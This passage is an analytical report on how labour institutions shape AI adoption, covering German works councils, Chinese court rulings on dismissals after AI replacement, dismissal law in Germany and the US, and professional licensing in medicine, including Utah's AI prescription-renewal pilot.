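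According to their managers, 82% of firms that had gained productivity from AI used the gains to improve products or reduce errors, 70% to cut overtime, 47% to reduce the intensity of work and 40% to reduce staff. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack rightly conclude that higher productivity need not mean fewer jobs. But they did not compare these firms with firms that had no council, so it is unclear whether the councils affected how the gains were used. Managers also have a reason to report better products more readily than job cuts.

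Heise's *AI Turbo in Operation*, a news report on the surveys, says that stressful intensification of work is less common where management involves the council from the start. The surveys asked managers and council members, not ordinary employees. As with the OECD survey of consultation, the link may also arise because considerate employers tend both to involve the council and to avoid putting stressful demands on staff.

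A University of Oxford project may provide a better test. It will combine official records of firms with new surveys of employers to study whether councils affect what kind of AI a firm adopts and how the firm uses it, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*. The project runs from November 2025 to September 2028. Until its main results appear, unions and employers will have little evidence for their arguments. The DGB, the main German union confederation, acknowledges in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) that reliable studies of AI's effects at work are rare.

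The wider European studies that Cazes reviewed have mixed results. One, by Belloc, Burdin and Landini, covers more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 countries and found more robots in workplaces with employee representatives. The link was strongest in countries where employers and unions set pay centrally. Workplace representatives have little control over pay in those countries, so the result counts against the idea that firms automate mainly to escape strong representatives in their own workplace. But this finding, too, is only a correlation.

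The best-designed German study of worker representation and investment concerns company boards, not works councils. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining used a 1994 reform that exempted newly founded stock companies from giving workers board seats but kept the requirement for older ones. Findeisen and colleagues cite the finding that worker representation on boards can increase capital investment, the opposite of what simple hold-up theory predicts. Workers held only a minority of the seats, however, so the result may reflect information sharing more than real power. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* claims more broadly that firms with co-determination digitalise more successfully, but the foundation belongs to the union confederation and has an interest in that conclusion.

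### Employers' complaints of delay

German employers say co-determination is too slow. In September 2026 their main association, the BDA, called for a reform of the Works Constitution Act, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*. The BDA says councils dangerously delay new equipment and health rules. It wants deadlines for negotiations, and the right for employers to decide alone in urgent cases until the conciliation committee rules. Its president, Rainer Dulger, argued that firms lose orders and competitiveness when digital projects drag on, which eventually leads to job losses.

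This complaint has some support. Covington, which advises employers, says conciliation proceedings often cause substantial delays. Krzywdzinski, who defends co-determination, told Heise that consultation may occasionally slow the introduction of a system, though he considers the time a good investment. Small firms may have a particular problem. Their councils often have nobody released from normal work to study AI, according to Gemeinsame Arbeitsstelle RUB/IGM, which links the university in Bochum with IG Metall.

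None of this shows how long councils delay AI on average. Measuring that would require knowing when similar firms, with and without councils, first planned a tool and first used it. In the Weizenbaum surveys, managers named data protection and the quality of their data as their biggest difficulties. Many firms also gave up on AI tools after trying them, including 40 that dropped one in IT and 21 that dropped one in human resources. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute many of these decisions to expected benefits that did not appear. If a council insists on a pilot and the pilot shows that a tool is useless, the delay saves the firm money.

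Deadlines seem the more reasonable of the BDA's proposals. If the deadline started only once the employer had handed over the information, a council would keep its rights but could not prolong talks to gain leverage. Letting employers decide alone in urgent cases is riskier for monitoring software, because a later ruling cannot undo what managers have already learned about their staff. For an AI assistant, a compromise would be to let the employer introduce the tool early with individual records switched off.

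IG Metall responded to the BDA that councils protect employees' health and rights and that the law should strengthen them, as Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026) reported. The governing coalition wants to make introducing AI easier and faster while respecting co-determination, and expects employers and unions to propose how. By December 2026 the two sides had agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

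### Fewer workplaces with a council

Most German workplaces have no works council that could delay new technology. *The Demise of Works Councils in Germany* (Kohaut and Schnabel, 2024) tracks the decline of councils using the same workplace survey as the robot study. It counts only workplaces with at least five employees, since smaller ones cannot elect a council.

| Share of private-sector workplaces with a council | 2007 | 2022 |
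| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10.1% | 7.8% |
| 51 to 200 employees | 46% | 34% |
| More than 200 employees | 81% | 74% |
| No more than five years old | 6.6% | 2.5% |

Large workplaces are much more likely to have a council, so councils represent far more workers than these figures suggest. They covered 38.7% of private-sector employees in 2022, almost 6 points fewer than in 2007. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung, citing more recent figures from the German Economic Institute, which is close to employers, puts the share at about one in three, down from one in two in 1996. In the public sector, coverage has stayed at about 87%.

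Part of the decline comes from turnover among firms. New workplaces are less likely to have a council than those that close. Councils also disappear from surviving workplaces, mostly small ones, at an average rate of about 7% a year. Kohaut and Schnabel found that councils are less common where the owner runs the business, where no collective agreement applies, and where management has set up another forum such as a round table. Such forums lack a council's legal powers. These associations do not prove that employers set up round tables to keep councils out.

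The councils' legal rights over AI grew in 2021, but the decline means that those rights cover fewer people, especially in young firms, which have no old systems to replace and may build their work around AI from the start. Employees in such a firm can still elect a council later. According to Covington, the new council can then claim co-determination over monitoring software the employer already uses.

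## The Hangzhou ruling: dismissal law when AI takes over a job

Dismissal law also covers employees who have neither a union nor a works council. In April 2026 a court in Hangzhou, a centre of China's AI industry, published a ruling in favour of a man whose employer had dismissed him after language models took over his work. The court rejected one legal ground for dismissal, which makes replacing people more expensive and gives employers a reason to find them other work. It did not ban replacing workers with AI, although several headlines presented the ruling that way.

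### From arbitration to appeal

The man, identified only as Zhou, joined a financial technology company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, earning 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. He matched users' queries with language models and filtered out content that was illegal or violated privacy, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*. In early 2025 the company offered him a lower-level post at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him. He learned only during arbitration that the company thought AI could do his checks, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*.

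Chinese employees must take a labour dispute to arbitration before they can go to court. The arbitration panel found the dismissal unlawful, but its decision, unlike that of Politico's arbitrator, was not final. The company sued in a district court in August 2025, lost, and appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, where it lost again. The court published the case on 28 April 2026, just before International Workers' Day, in a set of model cases about AI firms and their staff.

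The company had to pay Zhou more than 260,000 yuan. Ordinary severance in China is one month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful dismissal doubles it. *AI代替人类员工?* (德闻, 2026), a Deutsche Welle report, describes the award as double severance. But Zhou had worked there for less than three years, so double severance on his basic salary would be at most 150,000 yuan. The difference could come from bonuses, which count towards the average monthly pay used to calculate severance, or from the "related losses" that Sixth Tone includes in the award.

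EHangzhou also reports that the company offered Zhou 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him, and that he went to arbitration for more. It is unclear whether the award came on top of that money. If it did not, he would have done better to accept the offer.

### Was AI a "major change in objective circumstances"?

The company relied on Article 40 of China's Labour Contract Law. The article lets an employer dismiss someone with 30 days' notice, or an extra month's pay, after a "major change in the objective circumstances" on which the contract was based. The change must make the contract impossible to perform, and the two sides must have failed to agree on a new contract. An employer that meets these conditions owes only ordinary severance.

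The court found that the company met none of them. A major change typically means something like a merger or relocation. Swezey (2026) reported in *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* that the company was not shrinking or in difficulty and had acted because AI was cheaper. The company had not shown that Zhou's contract was impossible to perform. Its offer was also not a genuine attempt to amend the contract, because a 40% pay cut was unreasonable.

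The first of these findings is the most debatable. Ding Ye, who heads the court's labour division, told reporters that using AI to cut costs is an inevitable choice for firms in a competitive market, according to 德闻. If so, calling it a free business decision is a little strained, because a firm whose rivals all automate may have to follow them or close. The court's answer is that owners should bear this risk. They keep the profit when a new technology succeeds, so they should also pay for adjusting to it.

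The finding on pay matters more in practice, because other employers can act on it. The court accepted that jobs change. It advised companies to train staff for more skilled work before considering a sideways move, and to cover extra costs such as those of a longer commute, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). But the court did not say how large a pay cut would have been reasonable.

### The Beijing and Guangzhou cases

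Beijing's labour bureau had published a similar case in December 2025. A map company had employed a man since July 2009 to collect data by hand. In early 2024 it switched to automated collection and closed his department, and late that year it dismissed him on the same legal ground. He won at arbitration and in two courts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Under guidelines that Beijing's high court and arbitrators had issued in 2024, a major change counts only if it is unforeseeable and outside the employer's normal business decisions. The company had chosen to adopt AI, so the change did not qualify. The company also could not prove that it had discussed a new contract with him.

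This employer had a better argument than Zhou's employer did. It had abolished a whole department, and nobody in 2009 could have known that software would collect map data 15 years later. The courts treated technological change as a normal business risk even if nobody could predict the particular technology.

The third case, from Guangzhou, concerned Wei, a graphic designer. After he had worked at his company for three years, it brought in an AI drawing system, abolished his post and paid him just over 41,000 yuan. Arbitrators sided with the company, but two courts then ruled for Wei and ordered it to pay another 35,000 yuan, according to 中国网's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026), a report from the China Youth Daily. The company still employed designers for complex projects. Wei said he would have accepted such a post, but the company had discussed only his severance pay.

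Wei's case is the easiest to defend, because the firm still had suitable work for him. It also shows that the penalty can be modest, since the courts raised the cost of dismissing him from 41,000 to 76,000 yuan but did not reinstate him.

### What employers may still do

The Hangzhou court expressly accepted that employers may upgrade their technology. Its ruling does not stop the company from using AI for every check that Zhou used to do, or require it to preserve his old post. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), a New York Times report, therefore goes too far when it describes the courts as requiring employers to keep workers on the payroll even when AI has made their jobs redundant.

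An employer can also end a contract by agreement, usually in return for money, or let a first fixed-term contract run out and pay ordinary severance. Article 41 of the same law also allows redundancies because of "major technological innovation" if a firm still needs to cut at least 20 people, or a tenth of its workforce, after changing contracts. The firm must first consult the union or all its staff and report its plan to the labour authorities. It may therefore be easier to dismiss 20 quality checkers lawfully because of AI than to dismiss one. The courts did not consider this route in the published cases, so it is unclear how readily they would accept a subscription to a language model as a major technological innovation.

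Chinese courts do not have to follow one another's rulings, though they must consider the "guiding cases" of the Supreme People's Court. The Hangzhou case is not one of these, but its official designation as a model gives it influence. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, expects courts to examine whether circumstances really changed, whether the employer negotiated fairly, and whether it offered training and another post. Panels do not always agree, as the Guangzhou arbitrators' decision for the employer shows.

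### The employer's sum

The company paid Zhou 300,000 yuan a year. If the models did all his work at no extra cost, the company would recover the 260,000 yuan award in about ten months. But running and supervising AI costs money, so the real saving was probably smaller.

The company could instead have moved Zhou to the lower post at his old salary. Judging by its offer, the company valued that work at 15,000 yuan a month, so it would have overpaid him by 10,000 yuan a month. The overpayment would have taken 26 months to reach 260,000 yuan. If the company expected him to leave sooner than that, moving him would have been cheaper than dismissing him.

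The table shows the company's cheapest option at different levels of saving, where the saving is Zhou's salary minus the AI's yearly cost. It leaves out interest and legal fees, and assumes that Zhou would stay for the whole period unless dismissed. If dismissal cost nothing, the company would replace him in every row.

| Yearly saving from replacing Zhou | If the company looks two years ahead | If it looks four years ahead |
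| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 yuan | Leave him in his old job | Leave him in his old job |
| 100,000 yuan | Leave him in his old job | Use the AI, dismiss him and pay |
| 150,000 yuan | Use the AI and move him | Use the AI, dismiss him and pay |
| 300,000 yuan | Use the AI and move him | Use the AI, dismiss him and pay |

If the company plans over two years, it adopts the AI only if the AI saves more than 120,000 yuan a year, and it then reassigns Zhou. If it plans over four years, a saving of 65,000 yuan a year is enough, and it dismisses him. The law therefore delays the adoption of tools that save little, leads employers with short planning horizons to reassign staff, and otherwise makes employers pay to dismiss them. The delay may be short, since a model that saves 50,000 yuan this year could save three times as much once it is cheaper or better.

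Over two years, moving Zhou costs the company only 20,000 yuan less than dismissing him, so minor problems in the new post could make dismissal the cheaper option. A smaller pay cut would affect the comparison much more. If Zhou had agreed to 20,000 yuan a month, the company would have overpaid him by 60,000 yuan a year, and moving him would have stayed cheaper than dismissal for more than four years. So it matters that the court did not say which pay cuts are reasonable.

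Employers who know these figures will rarely go to court. They will offer the employee less than the likely award, and most employees will take it. Zhou's award equals 26 months of the difference between his old pay and the 15,000 yuan a month he turned down. If he had to take another job at 15,000 yuan and stay there for longer than that, the award would not cover his loss. He might have struggled to find better pay because he was 35, which many Chinese technology companies consider too old.

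Severance rises with length of service, so an employer with a choice will replace recent recruits first. The Beijing map worker had been with the company for over 15 years, so double severance would be roughly 31 months' pay, unless the cap for high earners applied. At Zhou's salary that is 775,000 yuan, and the employer would need more than two and a half years of saved salary to recover it, even if the AI system were free.

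### Enforcement and the "buffer period"

Guang Li, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, considers Chinese employment law more protective than Germany's in some respects. But Eli Friedman of Cornell University argued in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) that the state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce it rigorously. Many people settle for much less than Zhou. One woman in Guangdong checked AI-translated subtitles until her company gave the whole task to AI. She negotiated one month to look for another job while still working, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026).

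In October 2026 the Chinese government issued national guidelines on AI and employment. They encourage companies to explore an "unemployment buffer period", in which firms that introduce AI on a large scale would warn affected staff early and help them into other work. The text, published in 中国政府网's *国务院办公厅发文* (2026), does not set the length of this period or staff pay during it. 新京报 rightly warns that employees cannot yet claim it. The guidelines would not have strengthened the subtitle checker's right to her month.

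The guidelines may have more effect before a project starts. Officials must assess the risk to jobs when they review AI projects that need market-access approval and could displace many people. Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, already assesses large projects this way. By November 2025 it had examined 13 projects and put one on hold, partly because the project, a platform for managing power supplies, would support too few jobs. Such an assessment can block a technology altogether, which no ruling for a dismissed employee has done. But it also gives officials a reason to favour projects that employ more people than they need.

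Jiangsu province is considering another blunt tool, a minimum share of human work in labour-intensive industries. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a state information centre, suggested regulating displacement that brings no matching benefit to society, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). This idea is closer to the economics of so-so automation, but it would be difficult to tell which projects would cause such displacement before anyone has tried them.

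### Germany: a valid reason, with conditions

German law accepts more readily that AI can make a job redundant. Legal scholars compare AI to new software or outsourcing, according to 德闻. The dismissal act, which generally applies after six months' employment in workplaces with more than ten employees, allows dismissal for "operational reasons" if the work has permanently disappeared and the employer has no other suitable post. Labour courts check whether the business decision was arbitrary, but not whether it was wise. An employer can therefore decide to have a model check answers without proving that the company needed the change to survive.

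Zhou's employer might have had a stronger case in Germany. A German employer must offer a suitable vacancy before dismissing someone, even if it pays less, and can combine the dismissal with an offer of new terms. The employee can accept provisionally and ask a court to review the change. If the 15,000-yuan post had been the only vacancy and had normally paid that much, the size of the pay cut alone would probably not have made the offer unlawful.

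The employer must also choose fairly whom to dismiss, a step known as social selection. Suppose AI leaves work for three of five people who do the same checks. The employer must compare their length of service, age, dependants and any severe disability, and dismiss the two whom losing the job would hurt least. It can exempt someone whose skills it particularly needs. Otherwise, it cannot keep three people just because they are quickest with the new software. This may reduce its gains from the software in the first year or two.

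An employee who wins in a German court generally keeps the job and is owed the missed pay. Most cases settle well before a ruling, and negotiations commonly start at half a month's pay per year of service. For someone with Zhou's two and a half years, that is 1.25 months' pay, compared with the roughly ten months he won. A German employer with a weak case would have to offer more, since it risks having to take the person back.

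Larger cuts trigger a further procedure. An employer that plans to dismiss 30 or more people within 30 days at a workplace with 600 employees must consult the works council about how to avoid or soften the cuts. It must also notify the public employment agency, and the dismissals normally cannot take effect until a month later. Serious mistakes can make the dismissals ineffective, so the procedure gives an employer a reason to plan carefully or to spread its cuts over a longer period.

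### The United States: notice and disclosure

Most American employees work "at will": their employer can dismiss them at any time and for any reason except one the law forbids, such as race or union activity. The law does not forbid replacing someone with AI. Without a union contract or a promise from the employer, an American worker in Zhou's position would have had no claim, and the company would have adopted AI in every row of the table.

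The main US federal rule for large layoffs, the WARN Act of 1988, requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice before a mass layoff or before closing a site with 50 or more jobs. A layoff usually counts as a mass layoff only if it affects at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 people who make up a third or more of the staff there. An employer that gives no notice can owe each person up to 60 days' pay. At Zhou's salary that is about 50,000 yuan, less than a fifth of the award, and the Act would not cover the dismissal of a single employee.

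Some American lawmakers want better information about AI layoffs. Since March 2025, New York's layoff notice form has asked employers whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the cuts. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, along with jobs they leave unfilled because of AI, which no layoff notice would record. A Chinese lawmaker, Ma Yide, has gone further and proposed that companies submit an employment impact report before large-scale AI replaces workers, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal*.

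These rules depend on employers to name the cause of a dismissal, but Zhou learned the cause of his only because he brought a case. Many layoffs have several causes, and a firm may play down AI's part to avoid bad publicity or exaggerate it to impress investors. The Chinese rulings add a stronger reason to play it down, because an employer that admits it replaced someone with AI may now have to pay double severance. Others will therefore blame poor performance or falling sales instead.

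### Does dismissal protection encourage automation?

A high dismissal cost makes replacing current staff more expensive, but it also makes hiring riskier. If a firm sees a one in four chance that it will later have to dismiss a new recruit at a cost of 260,000 yuan, the expected cost of hiring rises by 65,000 yuan. A growing firm will then prefer a tool even when it costs slightly more than the recruit's pay. Dismissal protection can therefore slow the automation of jobs that people already hold while speeding it up for new work.

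The best studies use changes in the law that affected some employers and not others. From the 1970s, American state courts made exceptions to employment at will, at different times in different states. In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), Autor, Kerr and Kugler compared factories and firms across these states. After courts adopted the exceptions, fewer people moved in and out of jobs and fewer new firms started. Factories used more capital for each worker, but got less output from a given amount of labour and capital. This is roughly what we would expect if firms bought machines to avoid the risk of employing people. But employment also grew strongly after some of the changes, which the theory doesn't predict, and Autor, Kerr and Kugler called their results tentative.

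Italy provides a cleaner test because in 1990 it extended compensation for unfair dismissal to firms with fewer than 15 employees, while larger firms already had strict rules. Kugler and Pica (2008) found that small firms then hired fewer people and lost fewer people, relative to large firms. Cingano, Leonardi and colleagues (2016), in *Employment Protection Legislation, Capital Investment and Access to Credit*, found that small firms also increased their capital per worker and became less productive. Capital includes vans and buildings as well as machines that replace people, so neither this result nor the American one measures automation directly.

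*Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2023) found that countries with more worker-friendly labour institutions had more industrial robots, especially in industries with large sunk costs. Hold-up is worst in those industries, so firms may buy robots to escape it. This comparison between countries is weaker evidence than the Italian reform, because wealthy countries with expensive labour often have both strong protection and many robots.

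The effect on total employment seems to be small. In *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2006), Autor, Donohue and Schwab found that one of the American exceptions, which let employees rely on an employer's implied promise of job security, reduced the employment rate by 0.8% to 1.7%. Two other exceptions had no clear effect. At first, women, younger people and less educated people bore most of the loss.

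Dismissal protection may also have benefits that these studies miss. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014) studied the same American exceptions and found that protection against dismissal in bad faith led to more innovation. They argue that employees put more effort into new ideas when the employer cannot dismiss them to avoid sharing the reward. Experienced staff can also help improve AI. At JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, a customer service agent with nearly ten years' experience now trains the company's chatbot because he can see where its answers go wrong. The company says it has moved thousands of agents into new or upgraded roles, though no court required it to.

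None of these studies covers language models, and their results might not apply to them. A firm can now try an AI subscription before deciding whether to recruit, and cancel it the following month, which an Italian workshop could not do with a machine it bought in 1990. That makes it easier to avoid dismissal costs by leaving posts empty. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at a Chinese state labour institute, told 新京报 that companies may respond to AI by freezing recruitment or creating fewer jobs. In June 2026, nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 who wanted work already could not find it, though a weak economy explains much of that.

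## Doctors, lawyers and therapists: licences as a limit on AI

An employer can avoid dismissal costs by leaving posts empty and giving the work to software. Licensing laws prevent this for some tasks by reserving them for qualified people, even when a post is empty. A clinic that cannot find a doctor cannot legally let a program prescribe instead, unless the state makes an exception, as Utah did in 2026. Licences have kept professionals formally in charge in medicine, law and therapy, but AI has still entered these professions, and a licence does not guarantee anyone a job.

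### Power without a union

Only people with set qualifications may legally do things such as prescribe medicine or represent someone in court, and anyone else who does them risks a fine or prosecution. An employer cannot avoid this rule by outsourcing the work. Licences also cover more workers than unions do. Kleiner and Krueger's *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013) found that 29% of American workers needed a licence, and that licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar people without one.

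Members of a profession usually help to write and enforce its rules. Dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board, which sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The non-dentists had been charging less than dentists. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from competition law, because the state did not actively supervise it.

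Payment rules and liability strengthen the limit that licences place on AI. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, generally pays a professional fee when a doctor interprets a scan. A hospital that let a program interpret the scan alone would usually lose that fee. If the program made a mistake, the patient would have no doctor to sue and would seek compensation from the hospital or the program's supplier.

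These obstacles can be removed for a single product. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a program, then called IDx-DR, that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Medicare later created a payment for this kind of test, and the developer accepted liability for the program's diagnoses. Yet *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) counted only about 15,000 claims for such tests over five and a half years, although the country has more than 30 million diabetics. Permission alone did not lead to rapid adoption, because clinics still had to buy a camera, train staff and find enough patients to cover the cost.

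### What AI can diagnose and who may decide

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

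The physicians had a fairer test than in an earlier version of the study. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system solved up to 85% of the hard cases. The physicians in that comparison solved 19.9%, but they could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Generalists would normally refer a very hard case to a specialist, so the result on emergency cases, where the system still leads by 33 percentage points, is more relevant to everyday medicine.

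A high score does not give MAI-DxO the right to treat patients, but a hospital can use such a system to advise a doctor, who makes the final decision. Whether this makes patients safer depends on how often the doctor corrects the system's mistakes and how often the doctor overrules it when it is right. Suppose the system diagnoses 800 of 1,000 emergency cases correctly. If the doctor rejects 80 of the correct diagnoses and corrects 50 of the 200 wrong ones, 770 cases end up with the right diagnosis, fewer than with the system alone. If the doctor instead corrects 100 of the wrong ones, the total is 820. A rule that requires human oversight therefore protects patients only if the doctor can tell the system's good advice from its bad.

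### Radiologists, ten years after the forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five to ten years. He compared a radiologist to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff "but hasn't yet looked down" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*).

The ten years in Hinton's forecast have now passed. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% and that the country is short of them. That growth is modest, since the American population grew by about 6% in the decade after the forecast. Radiologists' average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate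 case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their employment to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

Radiologists have kept their jobs without refusing AI. About three quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that Knowable Magazine counted in early 2026 are for radiology, and the magazine describes AI as matching or exceeding physicians' performance.

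Rising demand explains much of the growth in jobs. Older people need more scans, and doctors order scans for more purposes. Besides reading images, radiologists carry out procedures, decide which scan a patient needs and discuss results with other doctors. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Hinton later said he had been speaking only about image analysis. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, later studied what radiologists do and concluded that Hinton's advice to stop training them did not obviously follow from his prediction.

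A hypothetical hospital shows how demand and these other tasks can together preserve jobs, even without licensing. Its ten radiologists spend half their time reading scans. Software cuts reading time by 30%, which reduces their total work by 15%, so eight and a half people could do it. If the hospital then handles 18% more patients, it needs ten radiologists again.

The licence matters more for uses of AI that hospitals have not tried. For example, US federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, so a clinic could not run breast screening on software alone even if the software were better. AI can still save work without removing the doctor. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial there with more than 100,000 women, radiologists kept authority over every image, but AI sorted the images by risk and most needed only one reader. Hernström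 and colleagues (2025) reported in The Lancet Digital Health that this cut the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

Licensing also helps explain radiologists' pay. An American radiologist needs at least nine years of medical school and training, and the number of training posts limits how many people can qualify. When demand rises, hospitals have to compete for the same people. Part of the $571,000 is therefore probably a worker rent, although some of it compensates radiologists for their long training.

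Demand and the software's limited scope seem enough to explain why the number of radiologists has not fallen so far. Licensing, liability and payment rules all discourage readings without a doctor, so their separate effects are hard to measure. These rules will matter more as the software becomes able to handle whole examinations, because demand alone would not give a hospital a reason to keep paying for a human reading.

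### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah's "regulatory sandbox" programme suspends state rules for companies testing AI. In January 2026 the state let patients renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI chatbot, for $4 each. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford University, the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as the company kept to a contract. The pilot covers about 190 medicines for chronic conditions and no controlled drugs.

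The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about medical history. It then approves the renewal or passes the patient to a Doctronic doctor (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that state officials hoped to cut costs, prevent gaps in treatment and relieve doctors in rural areas.

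#### The medical board objects

Utah's medical licensing board, whose members are doctors and physician assistants, learned of the pilot after it had started. In April, 11 of the 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that each refill requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and called the work "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

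The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that the board was only advisory and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The department also said that the law had not required it to consult the board, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). A profession's control over its reserved work therefore lasts only as long as lawmakers support it. The Utah doctors had only a letter to press their case, unlike dockworkers, who could stop the ports when employers ignored them.

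The board did gain some influence afterwards. It now has a working group that sees new proposals before the state approves them, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state has also removed two medicines from Doctronic's list and made the company pass the first stage of review separately for each group of medicines.

#### How much checking the state requires

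Doctronic was the first of several pilots. In each one, doctors check less as the system builds up a record.

| Pilot | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctronic: renewals for chronic conditions | A physician approves the first 250 requests in each group of medicines | A physician reviews the next 1,000 after the AI has issued them | A physician checks a random sample |
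| Legion Health: renewals of some psychiatric medicines | A physician approves the first 250 requests and must agree with over 98% | A physician reviews the next 1,000 and must agree with over 99% | A physician checks a random sample each month |
| Nolla Health: first prescriptions of acne creams | A physician approves prescriptions for 100 patients | A physician reviews each day's prescriptions, for 500 patients | A physician checks a sample each week |

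The terms for Legion come from the Utah Department of Commerce and those for Nolla from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla's pilot goes further than the other two because its system chooses the initial prescription, though only from treatments that physicians approved in advance.

Whether such a service can make money depends on how often doctors check its work. If a doctor's time costs $180 an hour and each review takes two minutes, a review costs $6, which is more than the $4 Doctronic charges the patient. If a doctor checks only one renewal in 20, the average cost falls to 30 cents per renewal. A licensing rule that requires a doctor to approve every renewal would therefore end the $4 service without banning any software.

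#### Results so far

In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. So for every 100 requests, the system would have renewed six or seven prescriptions that physicians wanted more information about, and it referred about nine patients whom physicians thought it didn't need to refer.

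An agreement rate of 91% would have been far too low for Legion's pilot. The test was also generous, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. But agreement does not measure safety, because some doctors ask for tests that make no difference, and some patients stop taking their medicine when they cannot get an appointment. At about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

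Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article by a physician, summarises later figures from records that journalists obtained in October. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 cases that reviewers flagged for safety, both physicians disagreed with the AI. Doctronic says its system now agrees with doctors 97% of the time and has caused no harm. Ten volunteer clinicians are checking Doctronic's figures for the state.

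The pilot is too small to have affected doctors' jobs. If each renewal takes a doctor three minutes, 600 renewals come to 30 hours of work over nine months.

The strongest criticism of the system is that it may lack patient data it needs. Some of the medicines require regular blood tests, and researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic found no public evidence that the system can read the results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' health records. It also compared the information available in the pilot with the limited information that human doctors often have when they renew a prescription.

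#### A doctor's name on every prescription

Every prescription from Doctronic's software in Utah goes out under the licence of a human physician, who is the prescriber of record, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Utah did not give the software its own licence. The state also requires insurance and forbids companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. But Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports Mello's concern that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability. Mello also told Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have hardly begun to consider who is responsible when a medical AI makes a mistake.

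The physician's role changes a great deal even though the licence stays in place. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told ABC News that he imagines each doctor managing thousands more patients than today, with software doing the routine work. The few doctors such a company employs might benefit, while other doctors would lose the visits that prescription refills used to bring in.

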